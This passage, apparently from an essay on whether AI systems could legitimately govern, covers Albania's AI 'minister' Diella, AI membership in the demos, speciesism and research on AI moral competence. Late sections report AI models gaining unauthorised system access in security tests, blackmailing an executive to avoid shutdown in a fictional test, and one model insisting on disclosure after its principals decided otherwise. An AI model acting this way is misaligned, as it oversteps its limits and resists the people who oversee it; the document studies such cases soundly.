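The people had not authorised Diella in Slater's sense either. No voter chose it for an office, and the decree gave it no powers that anyone could have voted on. Channels TV reported that the opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked "Who will control Diella?" and said his party would go to the Constitutional Court. On paper, the decree gave control to Rama, but in practice control also depended on the agency that ran the system. By September 2026 investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig public tenders at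 that agency, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). An AI's inability to take bribes offers little protection against corruption if the people who maintain it can be bribed.

Diella has also led to a lawsuit against the government. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha says officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent. Rama still defends the project. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he called Diella an AI instrument, a term that fits the decree much better than "minister".

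### What an entity needs to join the demos

The demos is the body of people entitled to take part in ruling. If an AI could belong to it, nobody could object that the AI was an outsider. Most democratic theorists who discuss membership assume the candidates are human, but some have asked which properties any member needs, human or not, and have applied the answer to AI. They start from two familiar principles. One would include everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the other everyone subject to the polity's laws.

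Both principles describe a relation between a polity and a possible member, but that relation alone would qualify far too many things for membership. A chess program has a goal, and a law banning chess programs would frustrate it. A vaccination law frustrates a virus in much the same way, yet nobody wants to give either the program or the virus a vote.

The first addition is a condition of patiency, which means having interests that deserve political concern for their own sake. The better version of this condition requires only consciousness, so that things can go well or badly from the being's own point of view. Requiring the ability to plan one's own life would imply that the interests of small children don't count. The consciousness requirement would include dogs but not viruses. It would include an AI only if the AI had experiences, and whether any AI does is unsettled.

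A member must also be capable of political agency. On a weak version, it only has to be a legal person, with its own legal rights or duties. An AI could easily satisfy this, because legislatures can give legal personality to almost anything, and New Zealand has given it to a river. But a parliament could then change who deserved a vote by changing who counted as a legal person. A stronger version requires the ability to follow the law, which would exclude the river. Capable AIs can already interpret vague rules and adjust when the rules change.

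The strongest version requires the ability to recognise the law as legitimate. One driver might keep to the speed limit only to avoid a penalty, while another might do so because she thinks the legislature had the right to set it. Only the second driver is responding to the law as an authority. To do the same, an AI would need to form moral judgements about who has a right to make laws, which requires much more than the ability to avoid penalties.

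A plausible test combines all three conditions: the right relation to the polity, interests that count, and the capacity to take part. Young children meet the first two and not the third, so their interests matter although they don't vote. A simple AI that could suffer would be in a similar position. An AI that reasoned well about justice and felt nothing would have the capacity to take part, but no interests of its own to protect. The test has costs, since it would also exclude some adults with severe cognitive disabilities, whom many people would want to include. (Whether it would be speciesist to include them and exclude a similar AI is a question for the view that humans should be governed only by humans.)

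An AI's relation to a particular polity may also be harder to establish than a person's. A woman who lives in Tirana is subject to Albanian law in a way that she isn't subject to Peru's. An AI might run in data centres in a dozen countries and answer questions from a hundred. If being subject to a country's laws were enough to belong to its people, an AI might belong to many peoples at once, and its membership in each would be unlike that of an ordinary citizen.

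### Persons without feelings

The patiency condition would exclude an AI that had no experiences. Such an AI might qualify under a rival account of membership, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take from Rawls. In *On AI Personhood Without Sentience*, Lazar defends leaving feeling out of this political conception of the person, and thinks people will soon be able to design AI agents that satisfy it.

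Lazar considers two responses. The first is to treat the result as absurd and revise or reject Rawls's conception so that AIs without feelings have no political status. The second is to accept the result and rethink political equality for a society that contains very different kinds of person. Egalitarian theorists have had an easier task because human beings are all fairly alike. They have never had to decide, for instance, how many votes to give a citizen that can copy itself.

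The first response needs an argument for requiring feeling beyond the wish to keep AIs out. The obvious argument is that a vote protects its holder, and a being for which nothing can go badly has nothing to protect. This is a strong reason not to give an AI a vote for its own sake, but a weaker objection to Rawls, whose conception is about who can cooperate on fair terms. An AI that made fair proposals, kept its agreements and pursued aims of its own would be doing its part, and other citizens might owe it something in return.

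Accepting the second response doesn't require giving such an AI everything that human citizens have. Lazar says this would mean drawing a new moral Venn diagram more than widening the moral circle. A dog can have a right not to suffer without a right to vote, and perhaps an AI without feelings could have a right to take part in some decisions without a claim to healthcare or a pension. Human citizens usually have all of these rights together, so political theorists have rarely had to ask which depend on feeling and which on the ability to cooperate.

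### A vote is not a title to rule

Suppose an AI met every condition for membership, and the hundred farmers who share the aquifer admitted it to their association. It would have one vote in 101 and would need fifty farmers to vote with it to get a quota adopted. It might persuade them easily because it knows more about the water than they do, but the quota would bind them because the association had adopted it. If the farmers voted against the quota, the AI would have no more right to impose it than any other member who lost a vote.

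Membership might also make the AI eligible for office, but only authorisation could give it the office. Many states reserve their highest offices for citizens, and a constitution could let an AI citizen stand for election, though it would still have to win. Authorisation can also give an office to someone who is not a member. If their rules allowed it, the farmers could appoint an engineer from another valley as water master. She would have authority over their wells while she held the post, but no vote in the association.

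The principle that everyone subject to the law should have a vote also counts against an AI ruling alone. Under this principle, an AI could claim a vote only if it were bound by laws that others had a share in making. If it made all the laws and nobody else could make laws that bound it, it would lose this claim to be a member of the people it governed.

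## The view that humans should be governed only by humans

Many people would not want an AI to rule them even if it had an excellent record, answered for its mistakes and won an election. On the moral reading of the human requirement, they would be right, because that reading excludes non-human rulers whatever they can do. This defence of the requirement is also the most open to the charge of prejudice.

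### The charge of speciesism

Sunstein's *Who Has Rights?* starts from a 1780 passage in which Jeremy Bentham compared cruelty to animals with cruelty to slaves. Bentham wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon someone to a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason. The philosopher Peter Singer built the modern argument against speciesism on the same comparison. A speciesist cares less about a creature's pain because of its species, just as a racist cares less about someone's pain because of their race. Neither race nor species makes pain hurt less, so the racist and the speciesist both need to point to some further difference to justify caring less.

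According to the teaching outline *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, Singer thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because humans are aware of themselves as existing over time. This reason rests on a difference in capacities, so a non-human with the same capacities would get the same protection.

The argument can be adapted to authority:

1. Two candidates for the benefits tribunal match in everything that bears on the job, including judgement, honesty, willingness to answer for mistakes and a lawful appointment.
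2. One is human and the other is not.
3. A rule that excludes only the second needs a reason why this difference matters to authority.
4. Belonging to a species, or being made of a certain material, is not such a reason by itself.
5. So the rule is arbitrary unless its defenders can supply another reason.

Singer's argument concerns how much weight to give someone's interests, and nobody's interests entitle them to rule other people. Refusing an AI a seat on the tribunal is therefore different from ignoring its pain. Still, a law that barred left-handed people from becoming judges would wrong left-handed lawyers, even though none of them has a right to be a judge. If the AI has no interests, a rule excluding it can't wrong it in this way, but the rule could deny claimants a better judge for no good reason, and they would then have a complaint.

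Sunstein says that treating non-human suffering as much less important sounds like "self-dealing". He is writing about rights, but the word suits authority even better. A trustee self-deals when he uses his office to benefit himself, and under a humans-only rule, humans would be reserving every office for themselves. Sunstein also asks, as a sincere question, how anyone could embrace speciesism without merely insisting on it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar begin with a similar question from Rawls: on what grounds do we think that justice constrains only our dealings with human persons?

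Some evidence suggests that people do react to what a candidate is made of. In six experiments, *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) found that people treated robots differently from humans even when the robots were indistinguishable from them. Participants thought the robots lacked qualities such as consciousness or a soul because they were not biological. The effect persisted when researchers reminded participants of the robots' advantages, such as superior memory. The experiments involved robots in ordinary jobs, not rulers, and participants could be right that silicon can't be conscious. But many people who reject an AI judge may be guessing about its mind from its material, which would make their view a version of the proxy reading.

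### Five cases that separate being human from other qualities

Henry VI became king of England before his first birthday, and a council of adults governed for him because he couldn't give orders. Being human is therefore not sufficient for exercising authority. The human requirement doesn't imply otherwise, but the case shows that its defenders already accept some test of capacity. Estlund (2019) makes a similar point about voting in *Epistocratic Paternalism*. Democracies deny young children the vote, apparently because they fall below some level of competence, so democrats and epistocrats disagree only about how high the threshold should be.

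An incompetent adult is a harder case. Suppose a town elects a mayor who is lazy and muddled but understands what an order is. Most people think she has authority until her term ends, and that a cleverer neighbour has none. She has authority because she won the election, since the same people would reject an equally muddled human whom nobody had elected. If they would also reject a competent AI, the reason may be that nobody elected it, and the mayor's case doesn't show that only a human could win an election.

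Thinking about intelligent aliens can help test whether those who govern humans must be human. People would object if an alien fleet took over Albania, but they would object to a human army too, so their objection might be to foreign rule rather than to the aliens' species. A better test is an alien infant whom a couple in Tirana find and bring up. She goes to school there, pays taxes, qualifies as a lawyer and understands her neighbours as well as anyone does. It is hard to see what would be wrong with making her a judge. Anyone who objects has to say what she lacks, and if they can name only human ancestors, the charge of speciesism seems fair.

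A human mind running on a computer would be a hard case for the view that only humans should govern, because it would have no living body. Suppose that a respected judge is dying and scientists reproduce the workings of her brain on a computer. The copy remembers her cases, keeps up her friendships and rules as she would have. If she is still human, then being human doesn't require a living body. Otherwise, she has lost her standing even though her judgement is unchanged. One reason to hesitate is that someone could copy her again, and then two judges would claim one seat. But the law could deal with that through rules about copying that don't mention species.

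The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines us discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. He expects that this wouldn't bother us much, and infers that species can't be what matters. Grau replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) that we would still regard the silicon half as human. In his view, we ordinarily think of human beings as a kind to which we belong, and this idea doesn't depend on anyone's chemistry or genes.

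If Grau is right, the human requirement may exclude fewer machines than it seems to. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an AI called Emma whose mind is much like that of an ordinary adult. Emma and the judge whose mind runs on a computer could have the same abilities and use the same chips. If the judge could remain in office but Emma could never be appointed, the reason would have to be their histories, since only the judge has lived a human life.

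The last candidate is an AI with every capacity of a good judge but a clearly nonhuman mind. It understands claimants, answers for its errors and holds its post under a law that the public supports. Only the moral reading would still exclude it. The other cases do little to support that reading, because in each of them something other than species could explain why people would accept or reject the candidate. Defenders of the moral reading therefore need an argument for loyalty to humans as such.

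### Bernard Williams on loyalty to humanity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave such an argument in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture and essay mainly about how people treat other animals, not who should govern. Williams claims only that human beings matter more to us, and thinks there is no absolute ranking of importance. Critics of speciesism often suppose that anyone who favours humans must believe in such a ranking. In his summary for the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that the critics were themselves trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

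As Grau explains, Williams then asks the critics for their own reasons, such as why someone might think that rationality matters but being human doesn't. If rationality matters because we value it, it has the same standing as humanity, which we also value. If the world is simply better for containing rational beings, the critic has reintroduced a cosmic ranking of beings that doesn't depend on what we value. Grau adds that our practices show a concern for humanity that goes beyond capacities. For example, we don't eat our dead, although a corpse can't reason or suffer.

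Savulescu answers that pain is bad, and that this gives us a reason to relieve it whatever we care about. Grau replies that if such reasons exist, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity. That seems fair, but it shows only that Williams's position could still be right. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* points out that people who judge that humans are not more important are also judging from a human point of view. If neither side can appeal to the universe, both have to argue from what humans care about, and many humans care about not excluding others arbitrarily.

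In Williams's best-known example, aliens wiser and better than us offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and, where necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities. He suspected that critics of speciesism would have to collaborate. Other people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as an ethnic group might resist assimilation by another. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts that Williams thought only one question would be left, "Which side are you on?" Grau quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide to remove our species, but he would have accepted the decision.

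The morally reflective AIs that Adelstein wants to put in charge are a lot like these aliens, and people might resist them for Williams's reason.

But a white supremacist could say the same things about white people. He could concede that they don't matter more to the universe, say that they matter more to him, and ask which side you are on. Williams acknowledged the lies and violence that often go with ethnic loyalty. But he noted that racists who try to justify themselves usually make false claims about other races, such as claims about their intelligence, while people who favour humans mostly treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Williams admitted that this did not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Savulescu objects that the difference is accidental, since a racist could offer no justification and people who favour humans could claim that only humans have souls. Participants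 in the robot experiments apparently did believe something like this, so the contrast is weaker for AI than for animals.

Williams's better answer to the comparison with racism is that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves and demand reasons from those who exclude them, while other animals "will never come of age". For him, the only question about animals is how we should treat them. His answer does distinguish a horse from a black lawyer whom the law bars from the bench. But an AI with every capacity of a good judge would be like the lawyer in this respect, because it could read the rule that excluded it, ask for the reason and notice if there wasn't one. A chatbot that recited the complaint because someone had trained it to would be different. So Williams's best answer to the comparison fails when the excluded candidate is an AI with a good judge's capacities.

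### Whether loyalty can settle who governs

Even if loyalty to humans is a virtue, it may only require putting their interests first. A father may rescue his daughter from a fire before a stranger, but if he is the justice minister, he may not make her a judge just because she is his daughter. By the same reasoning, loyalty to humans is a reason to choose whoever will govern them best, even if that is an AI.

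Grau defends the claim that being human can matter morally, but he doesn't try to settle when or how much it matters. A humans-only rule would need being human to be decisive in determining who may govern, a question he doesn't address.

The difference between interests and office also matters for deciding who belongs to a polity. Many people would give a vote to an adult whose severe cognitive disability prevents her from following politics, but not to an AI with the same abilities. This would be speciesist if species were the only difference, but usually there are others. She is someone's daughter and neighbour, she has lived under the country's laws all her life, and governments have often abused competence tests to keep people from voting. If an AI had feelings and a comparable life in the community, these differences would shrink, and only something like Williams's loyalty could justify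 treating the two differently. But nobody would appoint the woman to the tribunal just because she is human, so loyalty might explain why she belongs to the polity without giving any human a right to rule it.

Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. He thinks such an observer would find the suffering unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take on the world's happiness too, and Grau replies that this would be little consolation to anyone who really felt all that suffering. An AI ruler could be a problem without feeling any of this suffering. If it gave a human's interests no more weight than a pig's comparable interests, it might govern a city in ways that the residents hated. But they would be objecting to its values rather than to its being an AI, since a human who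 agreed with Singer might govern in the same way, and developers could try to train an AI to put humans first.

The alien story comes closer to supporting a rule about government, because the aliens impose themselves. A people can reasonably refuse to let uninvited outsiders improve them. Speaking of Research suggests that truly moral aliens would accept a principle against interfering with less developed civilisations. But resisting a conqueror is different from stopping your neighbours from electing an alien as mayor. The story supports a people's right to run its own affairs, but we would need a further argument to show that a people must never give an office to a non-human.

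### A people's record of moral achievement

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, gives a reason for a people to keep making its own political decisions even if an AI would make better ones. He imagines an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI, and uses this result to look for a deeper flaw in every form of epistocracy.

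The demographic objection to epistocracy, for example, doesn't carry over to rule by AI. If only knowledgeable citizens could vote, richer and better-educated groups would probably have more than their share of votes. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* separates the complaint that this is unfair in itself from the complaint that the advantaged would use their power in ways that harm everyone else. Under an AI ruler, rich and poor citizens would be equal in having no political power. No group of voters could change the law in its own favour, though the AI's makers might. Estlund's complaint about invidious comparisons doesn't carry over either. Someone who opposes epistocracy on these grounds therefore needs a different objection to rule by AI.

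Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives peoples, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, and offers it as a new reason to value democracy and as guidance on using digital technology in politics, however good that technology becomes at finding correct decisions.

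Suppose a country hangs murderers. Its citizens argue about it for thirty years. Campaigners lose several votes, the state hangs an innocent man, and a majority then ends the practice. In the country next door, a wise AI abolishes hanging in an afternoon. Both countries now have the same good law, and the second had it sooner. But the citizens of the first country recognised that they were doing something wrong and stopped. Citizens of the second can still be kind and brave in their own lives, and they may approve of the new law, but they did not bring it about, and the AI would have abolished hanging even if they had never seen what was wrong with it.

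Most objections to AI rule get weaker as the AI improves, but the objection that only humans should govern humans does not. As the AI makes the right decisions for people more reliably, they have fewer chances to make the right decisions themselves.

The innocent man is an obvious difficulty, because he would have lived if he had been born next door, and his life seems to matter more than his neighbours' moral record. Telling slaves to wait while their masters worked their way towards abolition would be worse still. But Donahue asks for an adequate opportunity, which need not be unlimited. Constitutional courts already stop majorities from doing some terrible things while leaving them plenty to decide, and an AI could perhaps do the same. If so, the objection counts against letting an AI make all the important decisions, but gives little reason to keep one off the benefits tribunal.

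A defender of AI rule could also say that choosing a wise ruler is a moral achievement. It might be, and a people that reviewed the AI's work and sometimes replaced it could add to that achievement, but not after an irreversible handover. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a subtler worry, that people might stop judging the AI even while they could still dismiss it. According to the paper, legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals, and hardly anyone would feel qualified to resist a judgement they thought superintelligent. People often ignore experts, so blind deference isn't inevitable. But if it set in, voters would approve the AI's rule without assessing it, like the judge who signs ninety AI drafts in a morning.

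Both arguments would also exclude some humans from governing. Donahue objects to every form of epistocracy, so rule by a council of brilliant humans would also deny people their record. And like a superintelligent AI, a human whose mind had been enhanced far beyond everyone else's would not be a relative equal.

### A society with AI members

Donahue's objection is easiest to apply when the citizens are all human and the ruler isn't. It is harder to apply to a city of 900,000 humans and 100,000 AIs who all meet the right criteria for membership, whatever those are. If the city bans a cruel kind of farming after humans and AIs campaign on both sides, the ban is the whole city's achievement. If the voters then elect an AI citizen as mayor, they give up no more of their opportunity than they would by electing a human.

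In this city, a humans-only rule would exclude some of the people whose record is at stake. Emma's situation shows what that could be like. She lives under laws and social rules but has no vote and can't own property. The company that made her doesn't let her develop political views, in case she angers customers. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* counts this as wrongful disenfranchisement, since she would seem to have much the same interest in taking part in politics as a human adult. If a share in a people's moral record is as valuable as Donahue's argument suggests, it would be valuable to her too.

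The situation would change if AIs multiplied until they cast 99% of the votes. The city might then achieve a great deal while its human citizens mostly watched. The humans could ask to decide some matters for themselves, as small nations within large states do. This might justify a human council for matters such as human schooling and, by the same reasoning, an AI council for matters that concerned only AIs. It would not justify giving humans sole authority over everyone.

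### Estlund's doubts about self-rule

A simpler objection to AI rule is that people in a democracy govern themselves and would lose that self-rule if an AI governed them. Estlund doubts that democracy gives them self-rule. In his view, democracy is a particular pattern of subjection to others. A voter who opposes a new tax, for example, must still pay it if others outvote her.

If the people as a whole governed itself, it would be ruling its members, and that wouldn't make each of them self-governing. Estlund says philosophers haven't settled whether a group can really be an agent, and that a group agent might still not matter morally apart from its members.

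Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to close this gap by arguing that citizens obey only themselves when the law follows the general will, because the general will is part of each citizen's own will. Estlund points out that, on this theory, voting is just the most reliable way to find out what the general will is. An oracle that knew the general will could rule by it and leave everyone just as free. So if an AI reliably found the general will, Rousseau's argument would defend its rule as well as it defends a parliament's.

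These doubts also affect Donahue, who credits achievements to peoples. If a people doesn't matter for its own sake, its moral record has to matter to the individuals in it. It could matter to them even if none of them is self-governing. A singer in a choir of two hundred may have wanted to perform a different piece, and the audience can't pick out her voice, but she can still be proud of the concert. Someone who marched against hanging took part in ending it, even if the law ending it would have passed without her. Citizens who voted to keep hanging can't claim the credit, but they had a chance to share in it. So Donahue's objection depends on people being able to take part, and democracy can let them do that even if Estlund is right about self-rule.

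Estlund considers whether people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, which is a more modest claim than a right to self-rule. In a democracy, nobody has a legal power over you that you don't also have over them. A ruling AI would break this symmetry, as a king does. It might also not be subject to the laws it made, which Estlund treats as a separate asymmetry. For example, an AI judge probably won't ever have to claim a disability benefit under its own precedents, as a human judge might.

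Estlund thinks such a right may have limits, though. Adults may overrule a child who is likely to make serious mistakes that they would avoid, and perhaps a wise ruler may overrule voters for the same reason. Overruling voters is in one way easier to justify than paternalism, because a vote is a share of power over other people, while many of the choices paternalists interfere with concern only the person who makes them. But greater ability is probably not enough, since nobody may take over a competent adult's decisions just because they would decide better. An AI's supporters would also have to show that voters fell below some minimum standard. They might be able to show this for the control of engineered viruses long before they could show it for schools.

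Like the other arguments from self-government, this one doesn't depend on species. A human dictator would destroy the symmetry, but an AI citizen with one vote, bound by the same laws as everyone else, would not.

### A rule for the time being

The humans-only rule is arbitrary as a permanent principle. Self-government supports a different rule, that a people should make most of its important decisions itself and be able to take back the others. This rule would exclude both the Algocrat and a human philosopher-king. It would allow an AI to hold a limited office for a fixed term if the people were free to choose someone else.

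The humans-only rule may still be a good one for now. Many countries set the voting age at eighteen, although some sixteen-year-olds understand politics better than some adults. An age limit is easier to check and harder to abuse than a test of political understanding. The humans-only rule could work in a similar way. Most adult humans have the capacities that authority seems to require, but there is no agreed way to tell which AIs have them, and companies selling AI systems would have a strong incentive to claim that theirs do. The rule may exclude a worthy candidate, and its defenders should count that as a drawback. They should also be able to describe the evidence that would lead them to change the rule, because otherwise they are defending it out of loyalty to humans.

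## Whether an AI could understand moral reasons and act on them

Anyone willing to relax the humans-only rule for a good enough AI has to say what the AI must be good at, and much of the answer is moral agency. Suppose a man asks the benefits tribunal not to make him repay £2,000, saying that the welfare department gave him the wrong form and that he has already spent the money on a wheelchair for his son. A good judge notices both facts, sees why they bear on whether it is fair to demand the money, and lets them affect her ruling. If the case makes her realise that she has cared too much about saving public money, she changes how she decides. A month later she is still the person who made the ruling, so the man can ask her to explain it.

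The abilities involved in understanding moral reasons and acting on them usually go together in adults. An AI might have some without the others, and views of authority differ on which ones legitimate authority requires.

| Part of moral agency | Views of authority that need it | Does it require consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising morally relevant facts | Every view on which an AI could rule | Probably not: a system can find the wheelchair in the file without feeling anything |
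| Grasping why they matter | Darwall's and Adams's; epistocracy, for decisions about values; Raz's, if having a view about what people ought to do takes moral understanding | Disputed |
| Being moved by them | Darwall's and Adams's; Adelstein's, since he wants AIs that care about moral truth | Yes for Himma, who requires felt preferences; others disagree |
| Revising one's aims | Adelstein's; the view that rulers act in a people's name, if the people's values change | Probably not: institutions revise their aims |
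| Staying the same agent over time | Darwall's; any view that relies on an appointment or election | Probably not: a court outlasts its judges |

The moral reading of the human requirement needs none of this, because it would exclude an AI that had all five.

### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who lands on Earth, speaks English and cannot leave. People must decide where TJ belongs in the moral community, and their intuitions conflict. Semler proposes to work out which capacities moral agency requires and then ask whether TJ has them. A further question is whether anything would change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms.

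Semler argues that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, is not necessary for moral agency, so an AI could in principle be a moral agent. Semler also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. A six-year-old who hits his sister may do wrong without being fully responsible. An AI judge like the six-year-old could wrong a claimant, but nobody could fairly blame it. Such a judge would not meet Darwall's requirement that those who make demands be able to hold themselves responsible.

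The main reason to think moral understanding requires consciousness is that much of morality concerns suffering. Someone who has never felt anything might know that pain is bad only in the way a person blind from birth knows that ripe tomatoes are red. The blind person can learn which tomatoes are ripe and why cooks care, but not what red looks like. Similarly, a judge with no feelings might know that losing £2,000 would frighten the man and how frightened people behave, and might give his fear the right weight, without knowing what fear feels like.

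Whether this counts as grasping why fear matters depends partly on what "grasping" means. For the claimant, it matters more whether lacking the experience would make an AI's rulings worse. Human judges who lack an experience often do rule worse, since people who can't imagine a hardship tend to underrate it. An AI might learn how much weight to give a hardship from what people have written about their lives, and researchers can test whether it does. But good rulings would not satisfy anyone who thinks a claimant deserves a judge who could share his fear. Semler leaves room for this view, arguing that a lack of consciousness would keep artificial moral agents out of some roles in the moral community without stopping them from being moral agents.

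Semler took a much less favourable view of the language models of January 2025, arguing that they had only a minimal level of the competence morality requires. Semler also argued that they could not act intentionally, because they had no mental states on either the interpretivist or the representationalist account. Interpretivists think that something has beliefs and aims if attributing them is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists look for inner states that represent the world.

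An interpretivist has some reason to take talk of an AI system's aims and reasoning literally if it is the best explanation engineers have for what the system did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The company had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. It blamed its own operational security, but also the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The case for taking such language literally is only as strong as the explanation, and it weakens if the system's aims change whenever somebody rewords its instructions.

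Semler also argues that delegating moral decisions to existing systems is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. On this view, a correct ruling from the AI tribunal would still deprive the man of a decision made for a reason. The objection would not apply to an AI that could act for reasons.

### Recognising what matters

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations of language models test whether the models' verdicts match people's on carefully chosen cases. But whoever writes such a case has usually picked out the relevant facts already. In a real tribunal case, the only mention of a relevant fact, such as a person's wheelchair, might be in a receipt on page 140.

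*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) tested AI models on five skills: identifying morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining what moral reasons they give, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Under favourable conditions, the models reasoned as well as people or better. They did badly when they had to find the relevant features among irrelevant details, a task much closer to a judge's work.

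A more recent dispute concerns Scale AI's *MoReBench*, a test that uses 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios. For each scenario, philosophers listed what a good analysis should include, and an automated judge checked the models' answers against the list. Strong models met only about 60–75 percent of the criteria. Scale AI concluded that moral reasoning was underdeveloped in AI models and largely unrelated to their skill at mathematics and coding.

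In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, which normally develop a line of argument and leave some considerations out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists for 100 of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6 and 89 percent of the philosophers' content, compared with about 70 percent in their essays.

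Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. Rewriting these criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Two of the models whose scores rose, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had proposed and reviewed the rewrites, so the second average is less independent than the first.

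The comparison of checklists is good evidence that models know what tends to matter. It may also show that such knowledge is easy to acquire. Checklists by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2 percent of the philosophers' content, although its essays covered only 54.4 percent. A checklist does well by being broad, and a model can learn a broad range of considerations by reading what people have said about similar dilemmas. Choosing which two considerations should decide this man's case is harder. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good checklists and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

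### Grasping why it matters

In a paper in *Nature*, the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). A model that had memorised good rulings could perform well without being competent. May doesn't think current systems are competent but says future ones might be.

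Researchers can look for moral competence by changing details of a case and seeing which ones affect the judgment. Someone who understands why lying is wrong will recognize that a lie to a spouse may become acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not because it is told on a Tuesday.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, applied this idea to nine models acting as agents. In one scenario, a model monitors an industrial site where chemicals are starting to leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the spill spread. In another, a model must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial firm's assistant must decide how openly to answer a question about personal data. Libert and colleagues treated either choice as defensible and tested whether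 each model chose consistently. They worded each scenario five ways, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times.

Rewording alone greatly changed how often models chose a given option. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate differed by up to 99 percentage points between versions that described the same facts and stakes. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case.

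The models responded more sensibly to rising stakes. Libert and colleagues measured this by dividing the net change in a model's choices by the total change. Suppose a model recommends the expensive plan 90 percent of the time when the extra cost is trivial, then 70, 40, 20 and 30 percent as the cost rises. The rate moved 80 percentage points in total and ended 60 points from where it began, so the model scores 0.75, before a correction for chance. A model that never reversed direction would score 1. The score was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 pairings of a model with a scenario.

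Libert and colleagues also checked whether models chose predictably and whether they changed course once everyone involved agreed on the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so committed to openness that it insisted on giving a customer details from the firm's documents, even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the online policy instead. The model seemed to miss the point of openness, since candid but wrong information doesn't help a customer.

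Three scripted scenarios can't establish how these models would behave in every situation, and several of the models have since been replaced by newer ones. The results do show that even when a model responds to the right facts, the wording can still determine its decision. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The models may have a stable moral outlook that the wording obscures, as fatigue obscures a good judge's views. Or they may have no outlook beneath the variation, in which case training their outputs couldn't fix the problem.

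*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts change with the wording of a dilemma or the format of the question. It gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 percent that changed when the models saw the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. The format of the question mattered even more. Across three formats, including one that asked for an explanation before the verdict, a model gave the same verdict every time in only 35.7 percent of cases.

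Some of this may be reasonable. A sensible reader might trust a first-person account less than a neutral report, because it can suggest that the narrator is hiding something. A verdict that depends on whether the explanation comes first is harder to justify, though human judges may be affected by the order too.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming a better judge. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained in moral argument by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But when it heard a dispute from each side in turn, it agreed with both narrators 44 percent of the time, about as often as before training (45.3 percent). A judge who agreed with whichever party was speaking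 would be no use to a tribunal. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced the rate at which it agreed with both narrators to 26.8 percent.

### Being moved by moral reasons

People sometimes know why an act is wrong and do it anyway. The clearest evidence on whether models do the same comes from Anthropic's work on what it calls agentic misalignment. In one fictional test, an AI working as an email assistant learns that a company executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models often tried to blackmail him.

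*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would commit blackmail or sabotage, or frame people for crimes. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI discussing its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Both sets of examples showed good conduct, so the additional improvement probably came from the reasoning.

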